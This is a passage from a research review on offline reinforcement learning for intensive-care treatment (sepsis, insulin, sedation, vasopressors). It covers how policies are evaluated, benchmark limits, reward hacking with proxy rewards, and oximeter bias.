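Every agent trained on four-hour bins did worse than the program that generated the data, and some did up to 60% worse than agents trained with natural timing. On binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved, so a research team relying on it would have mistaken a harmful policy for a large improvement.

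Binning probably causes this by reversing the apparent order of glucose readings and insulin changes, as it did in MIMIC-IV, and by averaging away dangerous highs and lows. FQE learns from the same distorted records as the policy, so its predictions contain the same errors.

The imitation policy did worst on safety. When it was trained on binned data, nearly all its simulated stays ended early because of extreme glucose levels. Staying close to the recorded behaviour therefore offers little protection when the records of it are inaccurate.

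The results with natural timing are the best evidence so far that CQL and IQL can improve on existing treatment, but the conditions were favourable. The clinician stand-in based its decisions on glucose, the insulin rate, carbohydrate intake and the time of day, and the researchers recorded all of these. No unrecorded factor, such as a patient looking worse at the bedside, influenced the dose, so the records had none of the confounding found in a hospital. For the same reason, FQE's accuracy with natural timing may not carry over to hospital records. The reward also measured the outcome of interest quite directly, so the trial did not test either algorithm with a misleading proxy.

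The harm from binning may also be smaller in real records. Frost and colleagues drew decision times at random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Decisions in the simulator were at most two hours apart, while the bins lasted four hours, and glucose responds to insulin faster than many illnesses respond to treatment. The size of the loss for sepsis policies is therefore unknown.

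### What the ICU-Sepsis benchmark can compare

In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark of Choudhary and colleagues, a policy's average score is its survival rate. Clinicians and a policy that picks treatments at random both score 0.78.

Random treatment looks as good as clinicians' treatment because of how the benchmark handles treatments that are rare or absent in the records. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, count 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, of which only 2,238 occur often enough in the records to support an estimate. For the other 87%, the benchmark uses the average of the supported treatments in that state, so a dangerous dose that clinicians avoided appears to work as well, on average, as the treatments they commonly gave.

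The software offers another rule, under which every unsupported treatment kills the patient and random treatment scores 0.01. Alif and colleagues propose reporting both results as the ends of an interval. The fatal rule gives a true lower bound, since nothing is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper bound only if rare treatments have *no hidden benefit*, meaning they are no better than the supported treatments that replace them. A third figure, which does not rely on this assumption, is calculated as if every unsupported treatment saves the patient.

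| Policy | Lowest survival | Highest, no hidden benefit | Highest, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, all treatments | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| IQL, all treatments | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| CQL, all treatments | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
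| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The narrow intervals for CQL and IQL are good evidence that these methods keep policies near the data. CQL used an unsupported treatment in only 3.6% of simulated stays and IQL in 1.5%, compared with 13.3% for BCQ when it could choose any treatment. Their advantage over clinicians is small, though, at 0.9 percentage points for IQL and 0.3 for CQL under the averaging rule. DeepVent's evaluation on ventilated patients implied a much larger gain of 12 points.

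One policy reliably beats another if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. Alif and colleagues applied this test to thousands of pairs of policies in which at least one used unsupported treatments. Without any assumption, the test identified the better policy in only 6.6% of pairs. This rose to 46.3% when they assumed no hidden benefit, but fell to 24.9% when they allowed a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit.

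Reinforcement learning is appealing partly because it might find good treatments that clinicians underuse, but the assumption also rules out finding any among the treatments they use least.

The benchmark cannot show whether limiting a policy's actions protects patients. Under the averaging rule, any policy that uses unsupported treatments can be matched in score by one that uses only supported treatments, so the benchmark neither penalises nor rewards the use of unsupported treatments. Under the fatal rule, using only supported treatments always scores at least as well, even if a rare treatment would help in reality.

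Alif and colleagues checked their intervals on a separate sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. When they used the exact effects of the supported treatments, none of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, as is necessary in a real benchmark, 10.6% were wrong. In one test with few records, five methods, including SPIBB and two constrained ones, appeared to beat IQL on the benchmark but actually did worse. Hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the share of wrong comparisons to 43.7%, from 7.5% in a similar test without hidden information. An interval that accounts only for uncertainty about the effects of unsupported treatments can therefore give false confidence when the patient's state leaves out something important.

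Choudhary and colleagues themselves warn against using ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice.

### Benchmarks with safety measures and natural timing

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, measure safety separately from treatment success. They use MIMIC-III to build simulators of individual sepsis patients that combine simple physiological equations with a neural network. The reward is based on the SOFA score of organ failure, with a penalty for vasopressor use. They measure safety as the share of time that blood lactate, which can rise when tissues get too little oxygen, stays below 4 millimoles per litre.

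One study tested a constrained policy on 70 simulated patients not used in training. One version made decisions at fixed intervals, and another chose when to make its next decision. With policies trained on groups of similar patients, flexible timing improved the average SOFA score slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but reduced safe time from 91.5% to 88.4%, which illustrates why one overall score is not enough. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and each policy came from a single training run.

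In a smaller offline test with ten patients, the researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with a version of CQL that also penalises unfamiliar states. When trained on data from the whole population, the modified CQL kept lactate in the safe range 90% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary Q-learning. The policy that had generated the data kept it there all the time, but that policy had trained on each test patient's own simulator.

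A constraint did not reliably keep new patients safe. In a second set of simulators, for patients with acute low blood pressure, the constrained policy trained on the whole population kept pressure at or above the safety threshold only 53% of the time. Constrained policies trained on each test patient's own simulator met the threshold much more often, especially with flexible timing, but a hospital cannot build such a simulator for a patient who has just arrived.

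MedGym lets researchers compare algorithms, decision timing and degrees of personalisation under the same conditions. Its weakness is that each individual simulator is trained on one patient's record of ordinary care. If that patient received more vasopressor whenever blood pressure fell, the record may not show what the drug did, and the simulator could get the drug's effect wrong.

Insulin4RL instead contains real records with natural timing. Frost and Harris extracted 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. They placed a decision at each glucose measurement because they reasoned that clinicians would be most likely to ask for advice then. They also left out changes in the insulin rate of more than 5.5 units per hour, so a policy trained on the dataset learns only moderate adjustments.

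Frost and Harris trained CQL and IQL policies twice each, discounting once by the number of decisions and once by elapsed minutes. All four policies scored higher than clinicians' practice under FQE, with time-based IQL highest. FQE's estimate for clinicians was close to the recorded outcomes, but the researchers could not check its estimates for the new policies because nobody had followed them. Insulin4RL can therefore be used to show that timing assumptions change the learned policy, but not to show which policy would be best for patients.

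### Vasopressin timing and trials in patients

The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2025, addressed a much narrower decision than most of this research. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained the policy with fitted Q-iteration, an older form of Q-learning, on hourly records from several American sources.

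According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned policy favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while clinicians started it at about 0.37. Guidelines suggest starting between 0.25 and 0.50.

Some trial evidence makes starting vasopressin earlier plausible. In the VASST trial, vasopressin appeared to improve survival among patients on lower norepinephrine doses, but this was a subgroup finding, which is weaker evidence than a trial's main result. In the VANISH trial, clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and fewer patients needed kidney support.

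*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting AI studies, describes OVISS's mortality benefit as larger than expected and advises caution. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. The two results can both be right, because OVISS studied when to start the drug rather than whether to use it. However, the OVISS estimate came from records and is open to the same confounding as the other estimates.

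*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that tests whether starting vasopressin earlier helps. Each hospital alternates between recommending vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 and when it reaches 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, in norepinephrine equivalents. The protocol's abstract gives these doses in milligrams, which must be a mistake. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

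VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds and does not test a learned policy. If the low threshold reduced deaths, that would support the general direction of OVISS's advice. The trial would not show whether tailoring the timing to each patient adds any benefit.

Human trials of learned policies have taken place outside intensive care. Frost and colleagues' review of 50 studies, which runs to February 2026, includes three:

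- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a proof-of-concept trial of glucose control in type 2 diabetes.
- Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) tested a policy that adjusted deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.
- Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

These trials show that researchers can train a policy on stored data and then use it with patients. They provide little evidence about sedation or vasopressors, where a wrong dose can kill within hours.

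### Evidence for each kind of restriction

The review classifies 13 of its 50 studies under BCQ, SPIBB, CQL, TD3+BC or a constrained method. Eleven of these used only records, and two used a diabetes simulator. The three human trials used other algorithms. The evidence for each restriction, from the review and the newer benchmarks, covers the following areas.

| Restriction | Patient records | Simulated patients |
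|---|---|---|
| Action limits | Sepsis, ventilation, ECMO | Diabetes, sepsis |
| Behaviour regularisation | Sedation, ventilation | Diabetes |
| Conservative value estimation | Ventilation, septic shock, insulin | Diabetes, sepsis, low blood pressure |
| Constrained Markov decision processes | Sepsis | Sepsis, low blood pressure |

Conservative value estimation has the strongest support, because CQL and IQL beat the policy standing in for clinicians on simulated patients whose physiology was not inferred from the training records. Behaviour regularisation also did well in a diabetes simulator, although that test included other safeguards. The evidence for constrained methods is weaker, because most of their simulators, including OGSRL's, are built from the same kind of hospital records as the training data.

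### The case for retrospective research

Defenders of retrospective research argue that it has to come before trials. Frost and Harris attribute the scarcity of trials to ethical and practical barriers, and present better datasets as a step towards running more. Old records also cover far more patients than an early trial could, and researchers can use them to discard thousands of poor policies without risk to anyone. Roggeveen and colleagues eliminated 93% of their policies with two evaluations.

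Retrospective work can also produce a question precise enough to be worth a trial. OVISS makes a specific claim about when to start a familiar drug, which would be much simpler to test in a trial than a policy that chooses among 25 treatment combinations every four hours. Roggeveen and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a simple model and refining it as evidence accumulates.

This is a good case for doing the research, but it supports using retrospective evaluation to reject policies more than to approve them. Frost and colleagues warn that overoptimistic estimates could be used to justify a trial of a policy that is worse than current care. Their results suggest that researchers can guard against this by testing the evaluation method in a simulator before involving patients. They would train the same algorithm there, prepare the simulated records exactly as they prepared the hospital's,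 and check whether the method predicts how the policy then performs in the simulator.

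## Harms the restrictions do not prevent

The table applies each kind of restriction to the invented seizure patient, for whom the best possible true score is −25. The hospital has records of 100 such patients, and each column describes a different problem:

- **Wrong goal:** The reward counts only seizure burden. Clinicians give the high propofol dose 2% of the time.
- **Misleading records:** The reward is the true score, but neither of the two patients on the high dose happened to come to harm.
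- **Wrong goal and bad habit:** The reward counts only seizure burden, and clinicians give the high dose 20% of the time and the low dose 32%.

| Method | Wrong goal | Misleading records | Wrong goal and bad habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −30.1 | −30.1 | −36.4 |
| No restriction | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Hospital-wide dose range | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Minimum count of 10, minimum share of 5%, or BCQ (τ = 0.3) | −30 | −25 | −60 |
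| SPIBB (threshold 10) | −30.6 | −25.7 | −60 |
| KL penalty or IQL (β = 20) | −29.9 | −30.6 | −41.0 |
| CQL (α = 3) | −30 | −25 | −60 |
| CMDP, budget of 10 for all sedation harm | −26.7 | −60 | −26.7 |
| CMDP, budget of 10 for low blood pressure only | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Minimum share of 5% plus CMDP for all sedation harm | −26.7 | −25 | −26.7 |

TD3+BC is missing because it chooses exact doses rather than one of four.

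Restrictions based on clinicians' past actions work best when the records are misleading. When the policy is trained toward the wrong goal, most of these restrictions bring its score back to about the clinicians' score, but only because clinicians rarely give the high dose. Once clinicians give it to one patient in five, most of these restrictions let the policy give it to every patient.

A budget for sedation harm works regardless of clinicians' habits, but fails when the harm is estimated from two patients who happened to avoid it. Combining the budget with a minimum share does well in all three columns, provided the designer has included the right harms. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

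### Delirium and later cognitive loss

Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention, awareness and thinking. It affects 20–80% of critically ill patients and is associated with death in hospital and long-term cognitive decline. Most of the policies described so far were trained with rewards and costs that include neither delirium nor cognitive decline. If two common doses control pain equally well but one causes more delirium, the rewards and restrictions used to train these policies do not favour the other.

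The obvious remedy is to add the missing outcome to the reward. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which studied a sedative that may cause less delirium than the alternatives. Their policy recommended a dose every six hours, and its return depended on whether delirium began. They developed and tested it on 2,531 intensive-care admissions.

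Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave the policy a higher estimated value (0.390) than the clinicians' treatment (−0.051). Importance weighting gave the opposite ranking, with 0.283 for the clinicians and −0.475 for the policy, but its effective sample size for the policy was only 3.33 admissions. FQE also looks unreliable here. Importance weighting values the clinicians' own treatment by averaging the recorded returns, which gave between 0.27 and 0.29 in each of the five test groups. FQE's estimates for the same treatment ranged from −0.570 to 0.436. Errors that large could explain the whole benefit that FQE estimated for the policy.

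A policy rewarded for the absence of delirium could also learn to keep patients deeply sedated. Bedside tests for delirium need a patient who can respond, so a deeply sedated patient cannot test positive. The policy would earn the reward if the records count such patients as free of delirium.

By contrast, Lee, Chung and colleagues' policy recommended an average sedative dose of 0.117 micrograms per kilogram per hour for patients who developed delirium, about half the clinicians' 0.236. The lower dose may be better for these patients, but confounding could also explain the recommendation. Clinicians give more sedation to agitated patients, and agitation can be an early sign of delirium, so higher doses would look harmful even if they were not.

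Cognitive loss that appears months later is harder to include, because hospital databases record little after discharge except deaths. Researchers would have to test survivors' memory and attention at follow-up visits and link the results to the hospital records. The results would still omit patients too ill to return, who may have the greatest cognitive loss.

### Harmful habits

Keeping a policy close to clinicians' behaviour preserves their bad habits even when the reward is correct. Suppose clinicians give the high dose to 20% of patients like the invented patient, the reward is the true score and the records are accurate. With a KL penalty of β = 20, the policy still gives the high dose to 5% of these patients and scores −30.6, which is better than the clinicians' −36.4 but well short of −25.

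Differences between clinicians can help reveal such habits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom clinicians had treated differently. They used 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III and considered four treatment options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. They found 19 such groups, and the policies they built followed usual practice outside these groups.

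In one group, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were reassuring. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors, with or without fluids, but two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. Clinicians may have been responding to the blood pressure reading rather than to the patient's overall condition.

Zhang and colleagues could make this comparison only because some clinicians had held back. When every doctor in a hospital shares a habit, the hospital's records contain no alternative to learn from. Researchers then need a trial or data from a hospital with different habits.

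### Too little treatment

A patient who cannot speak cannot rate their pain, so the chart may contain a low score or none. A policy rewarded for low pain scores, like the sedation policies of Romero-Hernández and Camara, gets no reward for treating unrecorded pain. If clinicians undertreated that pain, a penalty for departing from their doses keeps the policy's doses low too. Conservative value estimation lowers the estimated value of higher doses that clinicians rarely used, and a limit on sedation harm reduces doses further.

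The sickest patients are also at risk of undertreatment. The sepsis policy of Gottesman and colleagues recommended minimal care for them, and Riachi and colleagues describe another policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for severe cases. The second policy's developers blamed a shortage of such cases, but its reward also penalised high organ failure scores, which severely ill patients had even when doctors treated them aggressively.

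Similarly, two of Zhang and colleagues' three policies recommended no treatment for the two groups of patients with the lowest blood pressure. Doctors may have seen no way to save many of these patients, so treatment appeared ineffective in the records. A policy that learns from such records could recommend no treatment for a patient who might have survived with it.

The best remedy is to count undertreatment as a harm too. Designers could set limits on hours of dangerously low blood pressure and on pain, which nurses judge from facial expressions and movement. Limits on overtreatment and undertreatment can conflict. For the invented patient, a strict limit on sedation harm may rule out every dose of propofol, leaving a seizure burden of 40. If the designer also requires a burden below 25, no choice satisfies both limits. The program should then hand the decision to a doctor instead of leaving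 the seizures untreated.

### Normal doses that add up

Hourly doses that are each normal can build up to a dangerous level over two days. Suppose a sedative has a half-life of 12 hours, and clinicians usually give one unit an hour for six hours. The amount in the body reaches about 5 units. If a policy continues at the same rate for 48 hours, the amount reaches nearly 17 units, although no single dose was unusual.

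Including earlier doses in the patient's state does not always prevent potentially harmful recommendations. Zhang and colleagues included past treatment, but in two groups of patients who had already received high doses of vasopressors, their policies tended to recommend more vasopressor together with fluids, which clinicians were more hesitant to give. One of these groups had also received a lot of fluid and needed high oxygen concentrations, so some of the additional fluid might have entered their lungs.

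A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can address the build-up of a drug over repeated doses if the cost depends on the estimated amount in the body rather than on each dose. The estimate has to allow for failing kidneys or a failing liver, which can clear a drug much more slowly.

Small changes in behaviour can also accumulate. Suppose that each hour clinicians start deep sedation in 1% of patients not yet receiving it, and that it then continues for the rest of the stay. After 72 hours, about 52% of patients are deeply sedated. If a policy starts it in 2% each hour, the figure is 77%. A penalty on the hourly difference would be tiny, since the KL divergence between 1% and 2% is only 0.004.

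### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues developed a theory of when staying close to an existing policy limits the damage from a wrong reward. They measure closeness by a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. In the deep sedation example, the two policies' hourly decisions barely differ, but their occupancy measures differ a lot.

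They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the existing policy. For the invented patient, seizure burden is a correlated proxy (r = 0.37) when clinicians give the high dose 2% of the time. The correlation is positive because untreated patients do badly on both the proxy and the true reward, and the high dose is too rare to reverse it. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the existing policy. Giving everyone the high dose meets this definition because its true reward is −60, compared with −30.1 for the existing policy.

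Their theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σₚ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The gains are relative to the existing policy, and σ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the occupancy measures differ:

χ² = average of (new share of time / old share of time − 1)

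The average is over the states and actions of the new policy, so χ² is very large for a policy that spends much of its time where clinicians almost never did. The proxy is least trustworthy in those states and actions, because the correlation was measured under the clinicians' policy.

In the invented-patient example, the policy with the highest guaranteed gain gives 51% of patients the low dose, 45% the medium dose and 4% the high dose. The theorem guarantees an improvement of about 0.8 points over clinicians. The policy actually improves on them by 1.4 points, with a true score of −28.7, compared with a gain of 0.4 points under the best KL penalty.

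Penalties on actions alone have no comparable guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for almost any such penalty, the penalised score can rise in some case while the true reward falls. In their proof, a policy doubles the chance of a rare action that leads to a lasting bad state, much as in the deep sedation example.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward under existing practice. If clinicians give the high dose to 20% of patients, r becomes −0.36 and the theorem no longer applies.
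- The new policy must avoid every combination of state and treatment that never occurs under existing practice.
- Researchers need to know r to set the penalty, so they must measure the true outcome in at least some patients.

Even then, the guarantee only compares the average result with that of current care. The guaranteed gain can also be zero or negative even when a better policy exists.

### The glucose-control experiment

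Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the health risk from abnormal glucose, while the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The existing policy imitated a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
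|---|---|
| Existing policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalties on actions alone prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. Penalties on both states and actions achieved most of the gain that training on the true reward would have brought. In one simulator example, a policy gave insulin doses only slightly below the existing ones, and glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

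The result depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Of the seven strengths Laidlaw and colleagues tried for the χ² penalty on states and actions, only three produced a policy that beat the existing one. The policy scored −164.0 with the weakest penalty and −113.3 with the strongest. A very strong penalty should keep a policy near the existing one, so the score of −113.3 probably reflects a failure of training. Laidlaw and colleagues identified the best strength using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this is not possible when the true reward is unknown.

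Liu and colleagues also found that some policies trained this way still visited states and actions that the existing policy never reached. The neural network that estimated the divergence had not trained for long enough, and longer training reduced the problem. They propose preparing for the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. This improved worst-case results, but researchers still have to choose r.

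Distance from existing practice cannot always separate harmful changes from helpful ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties on this distance in small grid worlds. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the truly best policy above both the existing policy and the one that exploited the reward. When a real improvement is as unfamiliar as the exploit, a penalty strong enough to block the exploit can also block the improvement.

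An alternative is to repair the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy reward. A person then compares complete trajectories from this policy with those from a reference policy and says which of each pair is better. From these preferences the algorithm learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering it for behaviour the person rejected. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

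In four simulated tasks, including glucose control, using preferences to correct the proxy reward worked better than training on the uncorrected proxy with a penalty on the states visited. But the preferences came from the true reward rather than from people, and much longer training on the corrected glucose reward eventually made the results worse. Human reviewers could reject only the harms they could see, so they would miss delirium if the simulation did not include it.

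Both methods trained policies by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers with only hospital records would have to estimate which states a new policy would lead to, and those estimates are prone to extrapolation error.

### Oxygen limits and pulse oximeters

A policy can improve average outcomes while harming a minority of patients. Limits on each patient's expected harm protect that minority only if the measurements are accurate for them, and those from a common oxygen sensor sometimes are not.

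A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through a finger or ear. *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* (Healthcare IT News) reports that researchers and clinicians gathered evidence during the Covid-19 pandemic that readings were not always accurate in people with darker skin. When a reading is too high, the patient can be short of oxygen while the monitor looks normal.

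The sepsis method OGSRL limited how often oxygen saturation fell below 92%. Suppose that oximeters read four percentage points too high in one patient in ten, and a policy keeps every reading at 93%. No reading falls below 92%, but a tenth of patients have a true saturation of 89%. Allowing fewer low readings, or limiting them separately for each patient, would not help because no patient has any on record. More records from the same devices would contain the same error.

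The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about the problem in 2023. In January 2025 it issued *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft guidance based partly on concerns about skin pigmentation. The draft advises manufacturers on testing their devices across the range of skin tones. According to Undark (2025), it also recommends a label for devices shown to be accurate across that range and proposes a public list of them. The draft does not cover oximeters sold as wellness products.

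The recommendations are not binding and were still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even better devices would not correct old records.

The best current remedy is to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at about the same time, which measure oxygen more directly. Researchers can check the error separately in each group of patients and adjust the threshold. This comparison is also biased, because clinicians order more blood tests when they are worried about a patient. Raising the threshold for everyone would be simpler, but it would give some patients more oxygen than they need.

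### Human review, outcome rewards and monitoring

Supporters of learned policies can reply that a policy doesn't have to be safe on its own, because clinicians can review its advice, designers can reward outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals can watch for harm.

Zhang and colleagues' work supports the case for review. Because their policies differed from usual practice in only 19 groups, clinicians could inspect every recommendation. They noticed the extra treatment after high earlier doses and the lack of treatment for the sickest patients. In response to clinicians' comments, the researchers also added measurements and focused on patients with clearly low blood pressure. The estimated gain of the survival-based policy rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one, though both figures come from old records.

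Inspecting 19 groups before a policy is used is much easier than judging a new dose every hour on a busy ward. The study did not test whether doctors would notice and reject bad advice at the bedside. Review gives little protection if doctors accept nearly everything, and it lets harmful habits continue if they reject whatever is unfamiliar. Researchers could measure both errors by giving doctors a mixture of sound and deliberately harmful recommendations for simulated patients.

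Reviewers also miss some of the policy's errors because they see the same oximeter reading, may have the same habits, and cannot observe cognitive loss that will appear months later. They can also find plausible reasons for bad advice. If the policy advises withholding treatment from the sickest patients, a reviewer may conclude that treatment is futile, when the policy may have learned from doctors who had given up on such patients.

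Basing the reward on outcomes such as survival or delirium removes some shortcuts, but the dexmedetomidine study shows that it does not make the policy's effects easier to estimate from records.

Monitoring can catch harms that reviewers miss if it records events in the right order and uses measurements independent of the policy, such as blood samples, delirium tests and follow-up visits. But it can take a long time, because detecting a harm may require many patients. If a policy raised the rate of delirium from 30% to 36%, a trial would need about 960 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the increase affected only a group that makes up a tenth of all patients, the trial would have to enrol about 9,600 in each arm and analyse that group separately.
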